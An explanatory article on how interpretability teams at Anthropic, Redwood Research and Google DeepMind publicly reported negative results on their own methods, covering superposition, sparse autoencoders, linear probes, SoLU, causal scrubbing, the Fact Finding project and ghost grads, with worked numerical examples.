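# Interpretability teams publicly reporting negative results on their own methods

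## What interpretability methods claim, and how a team can report against its own

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, contains billions of numbers set by automatic training, with no record of what any of them is for. Researchers build tools to find out what information a network holds as it works and how it turns that information into an output. Some of these tools have worked less well than their makers hoped, and since 2022 several leading teams have published the evidence themselves. In the best-known case, Google DeepMind cut back its research on a popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, in March 2025 after a simpler method outperformed it.

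In a self-reported negative result, people who built or championed a method state publicly that it failed, gave misleading results or fell short. Readers need to know what the method was supposed to do to judge such a statement.

### Activations, features and superposition

A neural network processes an input by computing a series of long lists of numbers, called activations. Most language models are transformers, which keep a list for each token (a word or piece of a word) that every layer reads from and adds to. Researchers call this list the residual stream. The layers also compute other lists internally, whose individual entries are the network's neurons.

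A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this text is in French". Models would be easier to interpret if each neuron represented one feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires for the colour red and another for a dog's snout. Some neurons in real vision models do behave this way, but few in large language models seem to. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and an observer who sees that it is active learns very little about the input.

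One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. On this view, a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which may involve many neurons. A space of 512 dimensions can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are almost perpendicular. Because these directions overlap slightly, an active feature also shifts the readings for others a little, an effect called interference. Elhage and colleagues argue that there is little interference when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features are then seldom active together.

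*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest example, in which a network fits two features into a single number. Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the network stores the first minus the second. A stored value of +1 is read as the first feature, −1 as the second, and 0 as neither. This reading is wrong only when both features are present, because they cancel to 0. If each feature appears independently in 5% of inputs, that happens in one input out of 400.

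Small networks can learn arrangements like this on their own. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to compress five features into two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when features were common, but represented more than two when features were rare. The team added that it was very unclear how far this would carry over to real networks. Finding polysemantic neurons in a real network doesn't show that it uses such an arrangement either. As Shi and colleagues point out, if two features lie on perpendicular directions, rotating them by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the features still do not overlap.

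### Why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders

*Toy Models of Superposition* described two basic remedies for superposition, which could also be combined. Researchers could train models that have no superposition, or they could search an existing model's activations for the hidden directions. Bricken and colleagues, also at the AI company Anthropic, tried the first remedy and gave it up. They pushed networks to the point where only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and found that individual neurons could still be polysemantic.

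Their explanation uses an example with four features, A to D, that are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next token. The network has a single on/off neuron. If the neuron fires for A alone, the network predicts perfectly on A and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for two features.

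The remaining option was to search for features in the model after training, using what mathematicians call dictionary learning. Bricken and colleagues chose a weak version of it because they worried that a stronger algorithm might find features the model itself cannot access.

Their choice, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few units from a large dictionary. Each unit is a latent, and the hope is that each latent matches one feature. (Anthropic's papers use "feature" for both, which makes the hope easy to mistake for a finding.) In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give, with the notation slightly simplified, an SAE has an encoder that decides how strongly each latent fires on an activation x:

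fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights, bᵢ is an offset, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents' directions dᵢ and a constant c:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to lower a loss with two parts, averaged over a great many activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

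The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows as more latents activate or their activations get larger, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise lower it without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match.

In a small example, each activation is two numbers, and the model's true features are three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The SAE has exactly these directions as both its dᵢ and its eᵢ, all offsets are zero, and λ is 0.1.

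- The first feature is present alone, at strength 2, so x = (2, 0). The encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU leaves 2, 0 and 0. The decoder returns (2, 0), which is exact. The loss is the penalty alone, 0.1 × 2 = 0.20.
- The first feature is present at strength 2 and the second at strength 1, so x = (1.5, 0.87). The encoder computes 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Only the first latent fires, the decoder returns (1.5, 0), and the squared error is 0.75. With a penalty of 0.15 the loss comes to 0.90. Interference has wiped out the second feature.

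Further training would lower that 0.90, but it might not recover the true features. The correct answer, strengths 2 and 1, reconstructs the second activation perfectly with a penalty of 0.30. A single latent pointing in the direction of the two features' blend would also reconstruct it perfectly, firing at strength 1.73 with a penalty of 0.17. If the two features often occur together in that proportion, a dictionary with this latent can have the lower loss, even though the latent matches neither feature.

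### The claim of October 2023

Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023. They trained SAEs on eight billion activations from a transformer with one layer of 512 neurons, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Their main claim was that the latents were "significantly more monosemantic than neurons", meaning that each came closer to having a single meaning.

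The evidence for a few hand-picked latents is detailed. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Switching it off made the model worse at predicting Arabic. No single neuron served the same function. To judge ordinary latents, one author scored a sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the annotator could not even guess its meaning. The median latent scored 12, on a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The sample had only 162 latents and neurons in all, and the annotator was an insider, but neither fact easily explains so wide a gap.

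In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was then selling, using dictionaries of up to 34 million latents. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. Many latents responded to the same idea in several languages, and the team could steer what the model wrote by changing the latents' values.

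Both papers provide good evidence on how latents compare with neurons. That evidence doesn't establish whether the latents are the model's own features, or whether anyone can use them to do something that was impossible before.

### No answer key

Nobody has a list of the features that a real language model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary against one. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working and acknowledged that they had "yet to find anything satisfactory". One candidate, based on information theory, did not generally track how interpretable the latents looked. The team instead used a mixture of manual inspection, counts of how often latents fired, the reconstruction error, and toy models with known features. Templeton and colleagues used the training loss as a proxy for quality but called it imperfect.

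A team in this position can lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity for years without learning whether the tool captures the model's features any better or is useful to anyone.

An SAE can account for most of the variation in activations while recovering few of the true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that researchers can compute an SAE's true quality only on synthetic data, where they chose the features themselves. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as features, built artificial activations with about 20 features active at a time, and trained four leading types of SAE on them. When some features were much more common than others, as researchers find in practice, all four types accounted for about 71% of the variation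 in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

That fourth type recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, so the task was possible. One of the others found only 3 of 3,200 features but still accounted for about two thirds of the variation. Real activations are surely not sums of random, independent directions, so the recovery rates may not carry over to language models. But the results show that an SAE can get a respectable reconstruction score while finding almost none of the features it was meant to find.

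Korznikov and colleagues then tested SAEs on real language models, where they had no known features to check against. They compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model's knowledge. One restricted version still let each direction move up to 37 degrees from its random start, which is enough for some real learning. The similar scores are therefore clearer evidence against the metrics than against SAEs, and the team interprets them the same way.

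### Probes, baselines and AUROC

A linear probe is a much simpler tool, and researchers can check its output against known labels. It is a classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one property. Researchers might collect a model's activations on prompts that people have marked as harmful or harmless, and fit weights w and an offset c so that the score w · x + c is high for the harmful ones. They then test the probe on labelled prompts that weren't in the training data. A harder test uses out-of-distribution prompts, which differ in kind from the training data.

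The usual metric for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of harmful prompts that the probe catches against the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, as the threshold for raising an alarm moves from strict to lax. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A probe with a high AUROC may still be impractical as an alarm, because most of its alarms will be false if harmful prompts are rare enough.

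Probes are simple and take little compute, so they are a natural baseline for judging whether a more complex method is worth using. Researchers can compare an SAE with a probe by building a classifier restricted to a few of the SAE's latents. They don't need a list of true features, because the comparison uses a downstream task that people can define and score without mentioning interpretability.

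Probes also have limits. A probe can find only properties that someone has labeled, whereas the main attraction of SAEs is that they need no labels. A good score does not show that the model uses the property, because even networks with random weights make many properties readable by a linear probe. A property can also be present when the probe scores poorly. In the example of two features in one number, Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout captures only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, while a readout with a ReLU captures nearly all of it.

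Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels. The first and weakest is that the activation holds some information about the feature. The second is that a given kind of reader can extract the feature accurately, the third is that researchers have found the feature's actual direction, and the fourth is that swapping the activation for its reconstruction leaves the model's behaviour intact. The fifth is that changing the feature changes behaviour by the supposed route, and the sixth is that the whole account predicts what the model will do in cases it was not fitted to. A successful probe supports the first level or two, while researchers hoped SAEs would support the third and above. Evidence for one level does not automatically count for another.

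### Four kinds of negative report

Teams report against their own methods in ways that differ a good deal in what they cost and what they imply.

Correcting an error changes a number or a procedure but keeps the method. For example, Bricken and colleagues criticized their own earlier practice of judging neurons mainly by the inputs that activated them most. Many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single concept on those inputs, so the team sampled the full range of activations instead.

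Other teams state a limit alongside the claim. In the abstract announcing their Claude 3 Sonnet results, Templeton and colleagues also acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete.

To report that its own method failed a test of usefulness, a team has to compare the method with a baseline on a specific task and be willing to publish the result if the baseline does better. For example, in March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests.

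The last kind, a withdrawn premise, has the broadest consequences because it removes a reason for having done the work. Anthropic's team proposed in September 2022 that researchers might get clean neurons by building models without superposition, and concluded about thirteen months later that the approach was not viable. The superposition hypothesis has since lost some support too. In October 2026, a researcher rejected evidence for it that he had co-authored.

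## 2022 and 2023: early cases of teams finding their explanations incomplete

In June 2022 Anthropic published its first attempt to build language models with clean neurons, along with its own evidence that the new design hid some features while exposing others. It set out the general idea that September. In December 2022 Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, introduced a strict test for explanations of how a network works, and its own explanations fell short. A year later Google DeepMind reported that it had mostly failed to work out how a model looks up a simple kind of fact. All three teams tested their own explanations harder than the field then expected, but they differed in how soon they called the outcome negative.

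### Anthropic's more readable neurons

Each layer of a typical transformer has two parts. An attention part moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's information separately. The MLP contains the neurons. Each neuron computes a number, and an activation function then determines how much of that number to pass on. The usual function treats every neuron on its own. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced it with one that makes neurons compete:

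SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of the neurons' values. Softmax converts the list into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for the largest values, and the function multiplies each value by its share. For four neurons, the values 4, 0, 0 and 0 come out almost unchanged, while the values 1, 1, 1 and 1 each shrink to ¼. A feature spread over many neurons therefore shrinks much more than a feature on a single neuron, which creates an incentive during training to put features on their own neurons.

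The neurons looked more readable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. The team fixed this by adding a standard step called LayerNorm after the new function. LayerNorm subtracts the average from a list of numbers, then scales the results to a fixed overall size. With this step, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary models of the same size.

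To measure readability, some of the authors rated 60 random neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading about 20 passages in which it fired strongly, and counted it as interpretable if one rule covered at least 80% of the strongest firings. At sizes from 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. At the largest size, 64 layers, the shares were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60 that could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models of that size, so SoLU may not account for all of the improvement.

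LayerNorm also undid part of the competition between neurons. Suppose a feature is spread over four neurons as 1, −1, 1 and −1. SoLU shrinks this to about 0.44, −0.06, 0.44 and −0.06, which looks negligible beside a neuron firing at 4. LayerNorm then turns it back into 1, −1, 1 and −1, and the rest of the network can use it. The researchers read the neurons before LayerNorm, where such a feature is easy to miss.

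Elhage and colleagues looked for signs that this was happening in practice. One author took a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, examples that did not fit were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The team acknowledged that the check was informal and that the author knew which examples were which, but still warned that the design could "create a false sense that one understands all the features". On balance, they considered SoLU an improvement because they could now interpret many early-layer neurons that they could not interpret before.

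The team also treated the episode as the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition: performance fell when the design discouraged overlapping features and recovered when LayerNorm allowed them again. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the team had originally added LayerNorm to improve training and claimed only that the overlapping features explained at least part of the recovery.

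The SoLU paper included this objection when it was published. Anthropic's team added a second at least fifteen months later, after it had given up on designing models to have clean neurons and moved on to sparse autoencoders in October 2023. This was a warning about ratings based on a neuron's strongest activations. SoLU encourages strong activations to have one clear meaning, and the raters had seen mostly strong activations. The rise from 35% to 60% is therefore good evidence that strong activations became cleaner, but much weaker evidence that the neurons had a single meaning overall.

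### How causal scrubbing works

SoLU's raters had judged neurons one at a time. Redwood wanted to test whole explanations, which researchers had until then checked in various improvised ways, such as disabling a part they believed important and seeing whether performance suffered. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* set out a single procedure that gives one score for an entire explanation:

1. The researchers write down a hypothesis that lists the parts of the network that matter for some behaviour and the property of the input that each part represents. They are in effect calling everything else irrelevant.
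2. They pick an input and work backwards from the output. Whenever they reach an irrelevant part, they replace its activation with the one it has on another input, chosen at random.
3. When they reach a part that matters, they replace its activation too, but only with one from an input that has the same value for the property in question. They then apply both rules to whatever feeds into that part.
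4. They run the network with all the replacements in place and average its loss over many inputs.

Suppose a network takes in three numbers and checks whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The researchers believe that part A checks the first number. If they are right, swapping A's output on (5, 6, 7) for its output on (8, 0, 4) should not matter, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. If A instead checks whether the first number is odd, the swap gives the rest of the network the wrong information, and over many such swaps the loss will probably rise.

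Redwood preferred to replace activations with ones from other real inputs rather than set them to zero, because zeroing can put a network into a state it never normally enters. The replacement activations look normal but don't carry information about the right answer.

### What the test did to induction heads

The team applied the test to induction heads, which Anthropic had described in 2021 and 2022. These components of attention layers help a model continue repeated text. Suppose a text contains "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and "urs" later appears again. In the standard account, a head in the first layer has already marked "ley" as the token that came after "urs". An induction head in the second layer finds the token with that mark and copies it as the prediction.

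In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the team tested this account on a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. It measured the loss only after tokens where repetition is often a useful guide. The intact model had a loss of 0.160, which rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received unrelated text. The score is the share of that 0.053 gap that a hypothesis recovers:

share recovered = (0.213 − loss under the hypothesis) / 0.053

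The standard account recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The team then expanded the hypothesis in stages. It also separately scored the attention head's query (what the head is looking for), key (how each earlier token is marked) and value (what the head copies).

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
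| Includes the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also lets the head match on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leaves four first-layer heads untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Uses a simplified version of three of those heads instead | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The team preferred the last hypothesis to the one that scored 91%, because leaving a component untouched does not explain how it works. A hypothesis that left the whole network untouched would score 100% and explain nothing, so a score means little unless readers also know how specific the hypothesis is.

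When Redwood described the experiment to some of Anthropic's researchers and asked them to guess the result, they roughly predicted the 35%. They evidently knew that the simple explanation was incomplete. Redwood's Buck Shlegeris later said he thought other people had made the claim that induction heads were a simple circuit, meaning a small set of components that together carry out a task.

Redwood also tested one of its own explanations, from earlier unpublished work on a tiny transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The full explanation recovered 72% of the performance, but the scrubbed network's loss was 1.22, worse than the 0.57 it would have scored by giving the same probability for every input. The loss was so high because the network was very confident even when it was wrong. Even so, the conflict between the two measures makes it hard to say how good the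 explanation is.

### Redwood's change of mind

In December 2022 the team presented these results mainly to show that its method was useful, and it expected causal scrubbing to play a big part in its future interpretability work. Redwood abandoned interpretability research within months.

In a comment under *Causal Scrubbing*, one of the authors wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret the scores. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct. With the scores they got, the author could not tell whether the explanations were good enough for safety work or "so wrong as to be basically useless".

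Shlegeris was blunter in a January 2024 review, about thirteen months after the paper's publication. Shlegeris described its core contribution as "to produce negative results about interpretability" and was glad that these results had led Redwood to stop. Shlegeris thought that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size, and recommended judging methods by their performance on downstream tasks instead. The review also suggested reasons why few others had adopted the test, including that it makes their explanations look bad.

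Redwood acted on this conclusion even though doing so was somewhat against its own interests, which is a reason to think its researchers believed it. Their published evidence is narrower than the conclusion because it comes from two very small models. In a reply to Shlegeris, another researcher reported that published explanations of how a toy network does modular arithmetic had held up quite well under the same kind of test. A wrong explanation can also pass the test if two properties nearly always occur together in the data, because the results cannot show which of them a component represents.

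In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a December 2023 dialogue, Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disagreed mainly about how much of a model's performance an explanation has to recover. Greenblatt suggested about 99% for large models. By a rough estimate, recovering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would leave a model no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, so an explanation could recover 90% and miss everything that made GPT-4 more capable, and possibly more dangerous. Nanda found the point compelling but doubted the threshold, arguing that the important differences between the two models probably lay in a few crucial places. Nanda also suspected that some of the lost performance came from the clumsiness of replacing activations rather than from errors in the explanation. The three did not reach agreement.

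Other researchers later drew on causal scrubbing in developing ACDC, a method that searches for circuits automatically. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* developed statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves a behaviour, contains all of it and has no unnecessary parts, and applied them to six circuits from the literature.

### Fact Finding at Google DeepMind

Nanda's own team published a negative result the same month. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain how the MLP layers of a language model recall facts. They expected a lot of superposition there because a model has an endless supply of facts to store and a limited number of neurons, and they chose facts for that reason. They studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays: baseball, basketball or American football. Given a prompt such as "Fact: Michael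 Jordan plays the sport of", the model had to supply the next word.

The team did establish the overall route from an athlete's name to their sport. The first two attention layers gather the parts of the name at its last token. Five MLP layers then convert the name into an activation from which a linear probe can read the sport, and later attention heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt. For athletes with two-token names, the team could remove almost everything except those five MLP layers and still get the right sport 86% of the time on a filtered set of names.

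The remaining problem was how the five layers do it. They need something that responds to the combination of first name and surname, because adding a separate score for each would also give high scores to wrong combinations. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, so both would need a high basketball score. The made-up names Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan use the same four pieces, so their two scores would have the same sum, and at least one of them would also be high.

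The simplest candidate was a set of neurons that each detect a combination of names directly and output everything the model has stored about that person. In the detailed account of the tests, Google DeepMind reported three results against it:

- If these neurons worked independently, cutting the connections between the five layers should do little harm, but it clearly reduced performance.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team tested nine facts about Michael Jordan, and the neurons that mattered for one fact had almost nothing to do with those that mattered for another. The only moderate correlation was between the year Jordan entered the NBA draft and the year of an Olympic appearance.
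- The neurons should be doing the combining themselves. The team measured how much more strongly they responded to a full name than the separate names would predict. For the median neuron, only about 23% of this extra response arose in the neuron itself, and the rest was already present in its input.

The second idea was that early layers scramble each name into a unique code, and later layers look up the code. If so, a probe should do no better than chance on the early layers and then improve suddenly, but it improved fairly smoothly. The layers also reacted more strongly to athletes' names than to unknown ones from the start, although pure scrambling would treat them alike. The early layers did substantially, though not completely, break up the simple sum of first name and surname, so a weaker version of the idea may be right. The team found it extremely hard to devise a test that could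 rule that version out.

One neuron distinguished baseball players from the other athletes with an AUROC of 0.89, and disabling it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also fired on the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links".

### What the DeepMind team concluded

After six or seven months of full-time work, Nanda and colleagues had essentially given up. They suspected there was little to find. No rule connects Tim Duncan's name with basketball, so a network has to memorise the pairing, and it need not do so through intermediate steps that a person would recognise. They counted the failure as "meaningful evidence against the goal of fully reverse-engineering everything in the model". They recommended treating the early layers as a lookup table and studying its output activations with tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders. They thought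 interpretability could be useful without explaining everything.

A failed search is weak evidence that there is nothing to find, and the team acknowledged that it was nowhere near ruling out an explanation. The five layers have about 10,000 neurons each, far more than the 1,500 facts under study, so the data could support few conclusions about individual neurons. The hypotheses had come largely from Nanda's intuition. The first hypothesis failed several different tests, however, so the case against it is strong. The team also described an experiment that had initially excited one of its members and explained why its apparent success proved little.

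The paper cited its experiments on toy networks as evidence that memorisation is hard to interpret even when researchers know all the data, but it gave no details, so outsiders could not check this part of the argument. When a reader asked, the team replied privately that it had run several such experiments and left them out because the results were all negative.

In a later review, Nanda called the project's results "fairly negative" and said they had contributed to a move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models, two years before the team changed its wider research agenda. Nanda also thought the project had taken much too long and that few people had built on it. *Summing Up The Facts*, a companion study by Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), made more progress on recall as a whole. It found that several independent mechanisms each contribute to the answer and that the model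 adds their contributions together. In November 2025, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues wrote in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* that it was still unclear how MLPs store facts. They took the opposite approach and constructed MLPs that hold facts of their choosing.

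## 2024: corrections and stated limits in the sparse autoencoder work of Anthropic and others

At the end of *Fact Finding*, Google DeepMind recommended tools such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In 2024, DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all worked on training better SAEs and published faults in the method as they found them. Most of these disclosures were small, such as a bug, a fix that stopped helping, or a strange pattern that turned out to mean nothing. None of the three gave up on SAEs that year, but in October Anthropic compared SAE latents with ordinary probes on a practical task and found that the latents had only a modest advantage.

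### An informal format for small results

Many of the corrections appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of roughly monthly notes from its interpretability team. In each issue, the team asks readers to treat the results like those of a colleague speaking "for a few minutes at a lab meeting, rather than a mature paper". Some notes cover points the team considers too minor for a paper.

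Failures rarely justify a paper of their own, but Anthropic's interpretability team described one in its January 2024 update. Early on, it had tried dictionary learning on very small networks that classify handwritten digits, expecting these to be easier than language models. The latents looked meaningful, and several often matched different ways of drawing the same digit. But the team couldn't tell whether they were features of the network or just clusters of similar images. It had hoped the reconstruction error would stop falling quickly at some number of latents, which would have suggested the true number of features, but it found no such point. To get a low error, the sparse autoencoder needed either about as many latents as there were images or many latents active at once. The team moved on to language models but acknowledged that the same doubt about the latents remained there.

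Notes of a few paragraphs often leave out details of the experiments, so readers have to trust the team or repeat the work.

### Ghost grads

Training an SAE tends to leave some latents dead, meaning they stop firing. In very large SAEs, more than half can die. Dead latents waste computing power and can't easily recover, because ReLU keeps their value at zero when their weights change slightly, which leaves no gradient to train them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic had used resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new weights.

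In January 2024 Anthropic proposed an alternative called ghost grads. (The name refers to gradients, the signals that determine how training adjusts each weight.) It adds a term to the SAE's loss in five steps:

1. Run the SAE as usual and record the residual, the part of the activation that the reconstruction missed.
2. Run it again with only the dead latents, defined as those that haven't fired for two million tokens. Replace ReLU with an exponential function, which is never zero and always rises when its input rises.
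3. Scale the dead latents' combined output to half the length of the residual.
4. Measure the squared distance between this output and the residual.
5. Scale that distance to the size of the ordinary reconstruction error and add it to the loss.

Suppose an SAE reconstructs the activation (1.5, 0.87) as (1.5, 0), leaving a residual of (0, 0.87). Its one dead latent points in the direction (0.6, 0.8). After step 3 the latent's output is (0.26, 0.35), and the squared distance in step 4 is 0.34. If the latent pointed in the direction (0, 1), the squared distance would be only 0.19. Training therefore turns the dead latent towards the residual. It also pushes the latent to fire again.

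The team reported that ghost grads left very few dead latents, often none, and performed at least as well as resampling for the same number of live latents. The method roughly doubled the compute an SAE needed, but the team thought this was often worthwhile because a smaller SAE could then do the same job.

In February Anthropic disclosed a bug in its code for ghost grads, an extra loss term meant to act only on dead latents. For the first part of training, the code had marked every latent as dead, so the term had acted on all of them. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. The team also reported that ghost grads had made little difference in its first experiments on models with more than one layer, and said it didn't have a great understanding of when or why the method helped.

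In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (April 2024), Google DeepMind suggested why the bug had been useful. The extra term has the same total size however many latents are dead, so fewer dead latents means a stronger push on each. In an SAE with 10,000 latents, a single dead one gets a push about 10,000 times as strong as each would get if all of them counted as dead. The bug marked them all as dead, which weakened a push that was otherwise often too strong. DeepMind's team instead multiplied the term by the share of latents that were dead, which should have the same effect. Performance improved, and deliberately reproducing the bug then brought no further gain, as expected if the explanation is right. The team called the explanation a conjecture, though these results support it well.

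DeepMind also found that ghost grads, as Anthropic had described it, typically did worse than resampling in models ranging from one layer to 2.8 billion parameters. Anthropic's favourable January results presumably came from the buggy code. If so, anyone who followed the published description exactly was using a worse method than the one Anthropic had tested.

In March Anthropic withdrew its recommendation of ghost grads. After other changes to its training process, including bug fixes, several earlier improvements no longer made a meaningful difference. The team added notices to the January and February pages saying that its views on ghost grads and two other training tips had changed. In April, three months after proposing ghost grads, Anthropic published a full training recipe that used neither ghost grads nor resampling, because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training.

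The low rate of dead latents didn't last. In May Templeton and colleagues used the April recipe on Claude 3 Sonnet, and about 2% of latents were dead in an SAE with one million latents, 35% in one with four million and 65% in one with 34 million. A month later, OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reported that only 7% of latents were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4, although up to 90% could die without countermeasures. One of OpenAI's two countermeasures was an extra loss term that, much like ghost grads, trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. The two laboratories' SAEs also differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough. But Anthropic's correction evidently applied to one version of this idea in one training setup, not to the idea of training dead latents this way in general.

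### A pattern with no meaning behind it

The February notes also proposed an explanation for a puzzle from *Towards Monosemanticity*, published four months earlier. In very wide SAEs, most latents fell into a cluster that fired extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work, noticed that the encoder weights of these latents all pointed in nearly the same direction. Retraining the SAE from a different random start produced the same direction, so the pattern could easily be mistaken for a discovery about the language model.

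Anthropic traced it to the design of the SAE, which subtracted a constant from each activation before encoding it. A few of the model's neurons were only weakly active across the dataset, so after the subtraction the encoder received almost the same nonzero number from them every time. Suppose one of these neurons is always close to 0 and the constant is 0.2. The encoder then always receives about −0.2, and a weight of 5 lowers the latent's value by about 1 on every input, just as lowering its offset by 1 would. So when training pushes a latent to fire less, it adjusts these weights along with the offset.

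Useful latents also have large weights on other neurons. If a latent never becomes useful, training pushes it down whenever it fires, and it gradually loses those other weights. All such latents are left with the same few weights, so they point in the same direction.

The team proposed this as a possible explanation and reported that experiments on larger models confirmed some of its implications. It concluded that the sparsity penalty made latents go dead before they learned a useful direction. The cluster therefore provided no evidence about the model's features, but it showed how much of a wide SAE could be wasted.

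### A failure that later disappeared

In the same February issue, Anthropic reported that a new sparsity penalty had failed. The usual penalty grows in proportion to a latent's activation f, so training sets even strong, correct activations too low. Researchers call this shrinkage. The team tried a penalty that levels off instead:

penalty = (A/B) × tanh(B × f)

With A and B both set to 1, the penalty is 0.10 for an activation of 0.1, 0.995 for an activation of 3, and 1.00 for an activation of 6. The penalty for weak activations is about the same as before, but doubling a strong activation adds almost nothing to its penalty.

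The new SAEs achieved better combinations of sparsity and reconstruction quality, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. Too many latents fired very often, some on more than 10% of inputs. The team couldn't fix this and set the idea aside. The results are unusually direct evidence against judging SAEs by sparsity and reconstruction alone.

By August, Anthropic had tried the tanh penalty again and found that its latents were now about as interpretable as those of other SAE variants. The team guessed that the April training recipe had made the difference but didn't test which change was responsible. In January 2025 Anthropic published an updated recipe that used the tanh penalty as standard.

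A negative result from February 2024 had become misleading within six months, and the positive result on ghost grads had become misleading within two. Both results depended on a training process that the team kept changing, and the team could not have said in either note how long its result would hold.

Anthropic uses notices to flag errors and outdated results in its published updates, but not consistently. The January 2025 page has a notice correcting the range for an SAE's random starting weights. An earlier version gave it as −1/n to 1/n, where n is the length of the activation, instead of −1/√n to 1/√n. For activations of 10,000 numbers, the wrong range is 100 times too narrow. The February 2024 entry on the tanh penalty has no notice, even though the August result overturned it.

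### The limits of the Claude 3 Sonnet results

"Scaling Monosemanticity", published in May 2024, was Anthropic's most ambitious demonstration of SAEs, and it included a long section on their problems. The most basic was that the training loss was only a proxy for quality, and Templeton and colleagues did not know how to balance its two terms, reconstruction error and sparsity.

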